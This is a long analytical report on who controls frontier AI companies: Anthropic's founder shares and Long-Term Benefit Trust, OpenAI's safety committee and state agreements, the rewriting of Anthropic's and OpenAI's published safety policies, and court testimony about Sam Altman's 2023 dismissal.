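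No founder controls that share alone. It belongs to a limited liability company whose members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Four of the seven can decide how to vote it. If no four agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and only then do outside investors have real influence over general votes. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of Class A votes are in favour. The share's votes then also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

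The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Until then, the remaining members keep the full 50.1%, so if three founders are left, two of them could direct it. After the share lapses, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. Staggered terms prevent ordinary shareholders from replacing a whole board at one annual meeting.

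Outside investors also lost a board seat in the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force that October, found that common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis and inferred that preferred shareholders had chosen Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders decide who holds them.

Amazon and Google have almost no votes in Anthropic despite their large stakes. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, before a small dilution, all in Class N shares. They and other suppliers also have contractual rights that cover when Anthropic may draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. A supplier could use such rights to pressure a company that needs revenue from its next model, but Zinner cautions that the contracts do not show that any supplier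 has done so.

### The trust that elects the majority

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July.

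Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice of new trustees to the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq would ordinarily require this committee to consist of independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls the majority of the board. The exemption allows Daniela Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it does give management time to make its views known.

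Turnover has been high. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only Shah remained. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January, but he was no longer on the list by October. Frequent changes weaken the founders' original influence over the trust's membership and leave the trust with less experience of the company.

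The trust's four-to-three majority on the board has been less secure than it appears. Its designers described the original plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It reached four of seven in 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, took one of the seats in April. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, which left the board evenly split between the trust's three directors (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan) and three elected by others.

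Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for at least four months Dario Amodei could have settled many disputes between the trust's directors and the other directors. The trust still had its rights but had not filled a seat. The prospectus allows for such vacancies by describing the trust's directors as a majority of the *authorised* members of the board, whether or not every seat is filled.

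Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Without that seat, the trust would have only three of the seven directors, so whoever gives the approval has some influence over whether the trust can command a majority.

It is harder to establish how much the trustees know. The charter that loops examined entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Presumably they can then ask their directors to intervene. But it isn't clear that selling access to a model through an app would count as a transfer, so an ordinary launch might not trigger the notice. The briefings that Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy in April 2026 may fill this gap, but they depend on management to raise the right subjects.

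### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers allowed a supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers, as a "failsafe" against the trustees (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority would grow over time, because the designers expected experience to show whether the trust worked and thought a firmer commitment would become more important as the technology grew more powerful.

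*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized this provision. If stockholders can alter the trust without the trustees' consent, its independence depends on how many of them must agree and who they are. A trust that a few large investors could quickly dismantle would offer little protection against them. At the time, Anthropic had not published how many had to agree.

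The most often quoted figure is 85% of voting power, which replaced 75% as the threshold in an earlier charter in November 2025, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site with automated fact-checking. The figure is easy to misread. Longterm Wiki also found that the 75% route, which excluded some share classes from the count, was one of two, and that the other required majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. On the supermajority route alone, raising the threshold would have reduced the holding needed to protect the trust from just over 25% of the counted votes to just over 15%, but the other route might have made that protection useless.

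By October 2026 neither percentage was reliable. In the amended charter, loops found no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit the trust's choice of directors.

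The listing then changed the arrangement again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust, but only if the employees join them. The employees vote through Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described in September as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the shares as carrying votes on specified protections. Employees cannot use them to choose directors or stop a launch.

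It is unclear how strong a check that is. Employees know more about the company's models than any outside investor, and some joined because of its safety commitments, but many also own valuable stock and work for the founders. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, which shows how such a group may behave under pressure. OpenAI's staff had no vote, but Anthropic's employees would have one in a dispute between the company's leaders and four or five trustees whom most employees have probably never met.

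### Dismissing Anthropic's chief executive, or stopping one launch

With a full board, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei against the votes of the other three. If one of the four were unwilling, the trustees could replace that director and try again, with the extra approval if the director held the seat that requires it. While Kreps's seat was empty, the vote would have been tied three to three if each group had voted together. A tied motion fails, so Amodei wouldn't have needed his casting vote, which he could hardly have used on his own dismissal.

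The founders' special share fills only three board seats, so they could not use it to dismiss Amodei. But they could keep him on the board after he had lost his job, and they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. A determined board could remove Amodei within days, but it would then have to withstand opposition from the founders and perhaps much of the staff.

Amodei can stop a single launch himself, and the RSO may be able to. The board can also stop one by majority vote, because directors of a Delaware company may overrule any officer, even though Anthropic's safety framework does not ordinarily give the board a say. The empty seat would have mattered more in such a vote. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a model in the summer of 2026 and the other three had voted to release it, Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of a launch he had approved. His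 earlier approval would not obviously have counted as a conflict of interest, because approving products is part of a chief executive's job.

Accounts appear to differ on whether the trustees can stop a launch directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust can block company decisions. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the blocking power is the trustees' narrow veto over Risk Reports that rely heavily on what competitors are doing. In any other case, the trustees would have to persuade or replace their directors, which is slow when a launch may be days away.

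The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. The committee's position is similar to that of OpenAI's safety committee, but Anthropic's board can presumably enlarge, reduce or abolish the committee, and no state official has required that it keep its powers.

Shareholders can also go to court. A public benefit corporation's directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over this duty if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would have been enough. People harmed by a model could not sue over this duty unless they also owned stock. Judges also give directors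 wide latitude as long as a decision is informed and disinterested, so the threat of such a suit is unlikely to stop a launch.

### OpenAI's safety committee and the two states

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after several prominent safety researchers had left. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four original directors, so he helped oversee his own decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee without him. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee could now delay a release until the company had addressed its safety concerns. This authority came from the board, which could still have revoked it at that point.

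The restructuring of October 2025 gave the committee firmer legal backing. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object, and it accepted conditions in return. Its memorandum with California gives the committee the right to halt a model that meets the company's own thresholds and to require changes to safety procedures.

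The committee's right to halt a model that has passed every required test matters because Altman could otherwise answer an objection by pointing to the results. The committee can now accept those results and still conclude that the tests or the thresholds are inadequate. It does not have to prove that management broke a rule or replace anybody first, whereas Anthropic's trustees must usually work through the directors they elect.

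Delaware's attorney general added a condition that, on questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's commercial company may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors may weigh those interests in any launch decision. The legal difference is large, but a director who wants to release a model can usually argue that the mission requires it, for example because a useful model would benefit the public or because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead.

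The main weakness of these rights is that the people who would enforce them have conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation could use its power over the company's board to replace directors who refused to dismiss Altman. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they would have to remove themselves or admit that they had made a mistake as company directors. The foundation also owns 26% of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considered the settlement better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants.

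A few directors of OpenAI's foundation do not sit on the company's board. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano is also a foundation director, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He hears what the company's directors hear, so the foundation's board does not have to rely only on management's briefings. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, serving until 2024.

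OpenAI's outside check has more formal power over a single launch than Anthropic's does. Anthropic's is more clearly separate from the board that can dismiss the chief executive, because its trustees elect that board but do not sit on it.

### Companies where a founder, or an ordinary board, decides

Special voting shares are common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting rights at Meta. He is chair and chief executive, and his majority of the votes would let him replace any board that dismissed him.

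At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes. They could replace the directors, who could then replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Elon Musk has long controlled most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and he also runs the company. At SpaceX, as at Meta, one man therefore has the final say on whether to follow a safety recommendation.

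Microsoft has no controlling founder. Its shares carry equal votes, and its directors can dismiss the chief executive, as in most large companies. This makes management more accountable to investors, but they mainly want a return. No outside body with a safety mandate can elect Microsoft's directors or halt a model.

Anthropic combines founder control of the general vote with a trust that has no financial stake. Part of this arrangement has an older model at the *New York Times*, as Lichtenberg's headline suggests. A family trust there holds special stock that elects most of the directors. Unlike the newspaper's trustees, who come from the family that has owned it for generations, Anthropic's come from outside and lack the wealth and long attachment that make a family willing to fight for control.

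### The case for the trust, and the record of its use

The trust's designers argue that trustees without shares can put the public purpose first, while stockholders can still undo the arrangement if the trustees behave foolishly. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita also discussed Anthropic's stock market listing as an experiment. "Modest" was a fair description when Anthropic was a young private company, but it fits less well now that the stock market has valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

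Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees, which might protect the mission or compromise the trust's independence. Only one of those trustees remains, so the worry now is mostly about their successors and the habits the first group left behind.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The October membership supports his view. Its expertise covers global health, foreign policy, central banking and physics, though Anthropic mentions AI safety first in its own description of the trust. Trustees can hire experts, and their right to request an outside review of a Risk Report will help, but they first have to recognise that a report needs one.

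Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) observed that the company will ask investors for patience while it spends billions. Those investors cannot outvote the founders, so the pressure is likely to come in other ways, mainly through a falling share price and its effect on employees who own stock. The founders would need those employees' votes to overrule the trust.

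The trust has used its power to elect directors several times. There seems to be no public record of it removing a director, or of the trustees refusing to approve a Risk Report. Kreps resigned, and loops attributed his resignation to a probable conflict of interest.

There also seems to be no public record of OpenAI's committee halting a model. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until the company put particular safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever had to, because its proceedings are confidential. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra ten months later.

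The strongest known use of legal power at either company is the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but employees and investors forced them to reverse the decision, and most of the directors who had voted for it lost their seats. The case offers little evidence of how a board would act over a dangerous model, because an independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety.

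## What changes to published limits show about who can rewrite them

Boards rarely dismiss a chief executive, but AI companies often rewrite their safety rules and usually publish the new version. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026, some with a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. Finding out who wanted a change, and whether anyone inside the company resisted it, requires other evidence.

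### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each dangerous capability had a matching set of safeguards. This clearly implied that if a model acquired a capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop until they were.

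Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons as its own promise, but made security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model a recommendation for the industry.

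Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation applies if even one careless competitor is close behind.

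Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave *TIME* the same reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

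GovAI traced an escape clause through the earlier versions of the commitment. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act. The rewrite changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards for future models and could relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and will add to them if its rivals add to theirs or if it has a clear lead.

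### Who wanted the rewrite, and who could have stopped it

Holden Karnofsky led the work. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and took "significant responsibility" for it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, points out that he was not at the company when it made its original commitments.

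Karnofsky advised the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) but had no formal right to propose an amendment, which the policy reserves for the RSO and the chief executive. He seems to have had real authority anyway, but an outsider cannot tell how much persuading he had to do, because Kaplan's remark suggests that the leadership already shared his view of unilateral promises.

Anthropic had named Kaplan its RSO in October 2024. If he still held the post in February 2026, he was both responsible for compliance with the policy and one of the two people who had to propose loosening it. Either of the two could presumably have blocked the change by refusing to propose it.

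The board then approved the new policy unanimously, according to *TIME*, so the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must have supported it. They could not have outvoted the other directors if they had objected, because they lacked a majority until Vas Narasimhan took the trust's fourth seat in April.

Anthropic had to consult the trustees about the rewrite but did not need their consent. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an early company post on the policy, already describes this rule. The company presumably did consult them, but there seems to be no public record of their views, so they could have opposed the rewrite and been overruled without the public knowing.

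A unanimous vote is also weak evidence that everyone agreed from the start. Supporters of a proposal like this have usually settled the argument or worn down the opposition before it reaches a board. Karnofsky described a "very long and effortful process" and a fair amount of internal discussion about whether the new safety goals would motivate staff as strongly as the old threat of a pause.

Some of the people involved also had a financial interest in avoiding a pause. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the directors who voted. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was also posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where one commenter was astonished that critics had written so much without mentioning the fortunes Karnofsky and Dario Amodei stood to make when the company went public. This does not prove that money drove the change. Karnofsky's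 argument had been part of his thinking since 2023, when he and METR recommended escape clauses for much the same reason. But the rewrite did not need approval from anyone who was both independent of the company's owners and able to refuse.

### Rules that changed just before they would have applied

The timing of the rewrite is more revealing than the vote. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to give the public an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified the main risks of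 the model pursuing its own goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level.

Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a far higher one: a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case at either level.

Karnofsky's account partly supports the suspicion that Anthropic changed the limit because a model was about to exceed it. He wrote of enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the policy could force a damaging pause if they had them. He was thinking mainly of two higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leadership thought models might well reach within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as severely. He preferred to change the rule early because a change at the last moment would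 have looked worse.

Two facts count against the most cynical reading. Karnofsky had already been working on the rewrite for a year, so the February assessment did not prompt it. On the day of that assessment, Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material as an affirmative case would. Still, the timing is good evidence that the company's leaders would rather amend the policy than follow it when that requires a large sacrifice.

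An earlier, smaller change followed the same pattern. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard, ASL-3, no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. It put the standard into effect eight days later, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that it was more worried about large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards.

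Anyone who read the redline could see the altered footnote, but only Karnofsky's later essay revealed that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought the company was trying to stop even technical employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Others had a less strict standard in mind. Karnofsky thought the stricter one was unrealistic in the time available. The amendment settled the disagreement by adopting the less strict standard, which Anthropic could meet.

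### Why GovAI changed its mind

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at GovAI, were at first dismayed by version 3.0. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, they reasoned, but Anthropic would face much less trouble if it acknowledged an unacceptable risk in a report and justified going ahead. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would take the rewrite as permission to weaken their own.

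Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause more favourably after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could also have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and offer something in return, which it did with its Risk Reports and a public "roadmap" of safety goals. The company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund had doubted that it would ever pause, so they thought less had been lost than other critics did.

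Williams and Freund supported the rewrite with reservations. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested that it could have promised to get board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability, without giving up much. Anthropic has not made that promise in any of the four versions since. Their case for the rewrite also depends on the quality of the reports, which nobody could judge from the text of the policy.

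### Military bans and rivals' releases

OpenAI and Google have removed published limits with less explanation. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned weapons development and all "military and warfare" uses. The new version dropped the general ban on military work but still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer and did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported two days later. Anna Makanju, then a vice-president, later said the blanket ban had appeared to rule out work the company wanted to do, such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon's research agency.

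The deletion also changed who decides. A salesperson could apply the blanket ban and turn away an army without consulting anybody, but the new rule required someone at OpenAI to judge whether a particular military use would cause harm. OpenAI did not specify in the policy who that would be. The contract disputes of 2026 show what such a judgement can involve.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, responded with a set of principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with a promise to use human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of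 Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead it. Employees had won the list by protesting, but they had no right to block its removal.

Under its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would not release a model whose remaining risk was above "medium". In April 2025 it replaced this limit with a requirement for adequate safeguards on more dangerous models. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival's release had changed the level of risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and remain more protective than the rival.

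The last condition prevents a simple race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful developer set the baseline against which OpenAI measures its safeguards. OpenAI's staff would make all the judgements. Sharon Goldman and Jeremy Kahn reported reactions in *Fortune*. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the company, took the clause to mean that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Other specialists welcomed the new text for its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards.

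In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, this time under pressure to tighten it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work. If he is right, staff had some influence over the decision because the company could not easily replace them, even though the framework gave them no vote.

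| Change | Who proposed or explained it | Who approved it | Who inside could have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its ban on military use (January 2024) | A vice-president explained it afterwards | Not disclosed | Nobody named |
| Google drops its weapons pledge (February 2025) | Hassabis and Manyika explained it | Not disclosed | Nobody named |
| OpenAI adds its competitor clause (April 2025) | Not disclosed | Presumably the chief executive or a designee | The board; the Safety Advisory Group could only advise |
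| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause (February 2026) | Karnofsky led the drafting; the chief executive and RSO had the right to propose it | The board, unanimously | The chief executive, the RSO or the board; the trust had a right only to be consulted |
| OpenAI begins a new rewrite (August 2026) | OpenAI announced it; no author named | No new text published by early December | The board |

None of these companies has disclosed a vote against a change, or an objection from a named member of staff.

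### Can a company bind itself?

Karnofsky has reasons besides competition for opposing rigid promises. He thinks companies cannot foresee which safeguards will matter, so a fixed rule can force staff to work on the wrong ones. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position over biological weapons for more than nine months, despite running a large controlled trial. He argues that a company that stopped work alone at that point would look alarmist, encourage its rivals and help them raise money.

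Critics on LessWrong mostly attacked a different point. One reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company, and had invited outsiders to hold it to account. This commenter thought the company would pause only if its leadership considered pausing a good idea, and would otherwise change the policy. "That's not how commitments work," the commenter wrote, arguing that Anthropic should have presented the RSP as an internal document that it published for transparency. Another critic wrote that people had relied on the promise when choosing their careers.

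Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its policy was a binding promise. He was less sure that many people had relied on that promise, because he had seen few specific examples. He rejected the idea that the company could revise the policy at will, because this revision had taken him a year.

Both sides can be right, because a rule still has some force even if its author can change it. A company's leaders will keep a rule as long as rewriting it would hurt them more, through lost trust, resignations and months of argument, than they think they would gain by going ahead when the rule requires them to stop. Publishing a promise increases the harm from rewriting it, which is why staff can use it to win ordinary disputes. Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic's work on preventing users from getting around its safeguards against weapons misuse. He says many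 departments with other priorities cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership supported it.

A rule of this kind is weak because G rises with the value of the models, and nothing makes C rise too. It holds when following it means a delay of a few days, but may fail when the delay would make the company fall behind its competitors. Dropping the promise also lowers C in the next dispute, since the company can no longer be accused of breaking it. This was the substance of GovAI's first objection. By contrast, OpenAI cannot rewrite its agreement with California's attorney general alone.

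If Karnofsky is right that one company pausing alone can do harm, a binding promise by one company to pause might be a bad promise. That is a good argument against making the promise, but a less persuasive defence of having let people believe in it for more than two years.

Anthropic did slow down later, though no rule required it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said that no particular incident had prompted it. The announcement suggests that the leadership meant it when it stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause. But six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the years that Karnofsky feared, and the company's leaders could choose when to pause and for how long.

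Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He asked for laws to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would closely resemble the rule Anthropic had dropped in February, but they would also apply to its competitors, and Anthropic could not amend them.

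### What redlines reveal and what they leave out

Comparing versions of a policy line by line is most useful for catching small changes in who decides. In its notes on the October 2024 version, Anthropic said its board would no longer approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often. This made practical sense, but it gave staff more control over how the company measures danger. The change attracted far less attention than the later decision about pausing.

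Redlines are less helpful for large changes. Anthropic published them for version 2.2 of its policy and for every version from 3.1 to 3.4, but its policy page listed none for version 3.0, which the changelog called a "comprehensive rewrite". Readers had to compare the old and new texts themselves. GovAI did so and found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with a reference to cyber operations, without explanation.

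A company's own list of changes can also be incomplete. When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, noticed that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI's summary had not mentioned this. Adler was glad to see the framework updated, but complained that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". A decision to let customers fine-tune a model still falls under the approval process, but staff have more freedom over what they test.

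Comparing texts also misses decisions that a company makes without changing the text. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei announced the delay in training, but the latest version listed there was still 3.4, from July.

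## Sworn testimony and court records about OpenAI

A lawsuit can expose decisions that don't appear in any published policy. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's emails and messages and can question witnesses under oath before the trial, in sessions called depositions. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, unlike anonymous sources who mislead reporters. Lawyers can also show a witness a document and ask who wrote it and why.

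Most of the public testimony about how OpenAI makes decisions comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. He accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to argue that he was dishonest. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to discredit the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023. When they questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in October 2025, they asked how often two of those directors attended board meetings in person and whether one of them had connections to Anthropic. Neither side had much reason to ask how the company approved an ordinary launch.

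The public record is also incomplete because the court unsealed only parts of the depositions of the main figures, including Altman, Sutskever and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say what his stake in OpenAI was worth, but he said it had grown since he left. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both facts gave him a reason to avoid criticizing the company, so his criticism of Altman deserves more weight than the same words from Musk would.

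The three-week trial in Oakland in spring 2026 did not settle whether the critics were right. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors therefore never considered the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

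OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, denied that his client had won on a technicality. He called the decision "a substantive one" because, in his view, it meant that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor (*Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Even on that reading, the verdict concerns Musk's conduct, and the court made no finding on whether Altman had misled his colleagues or his board.

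### How the board dismissed Altman and lost

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board needed nobody else's consent. Sutskever, who was both a director and chief scientist, testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He did not call this planning, because removal had not been feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The board's rights did not change during that year.

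Independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley took part in the discussions. At their request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

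Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with the colleagues involved, and he did not know whether the other directors had interviewed the people he had suggested. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The board had depended on Altman for information, and it got around him only by relying on two of his subordinates.

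Murati supported much of the memo under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman was "not always" candid with her by the autumn of 2023, undermined her, and pitted executives against one another. But she was an uncertain ally for the directors, who made her interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that she discussed his possible return with Altman while privately supporting the directors' decision to remove him. Fortune (2026) recounts a text exchange from the trial in which he asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied "Sam this is very bad". The directors soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch.

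Toner said in her deposition that Murati had been watching to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Murati. In the interview, Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. According to the same report, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

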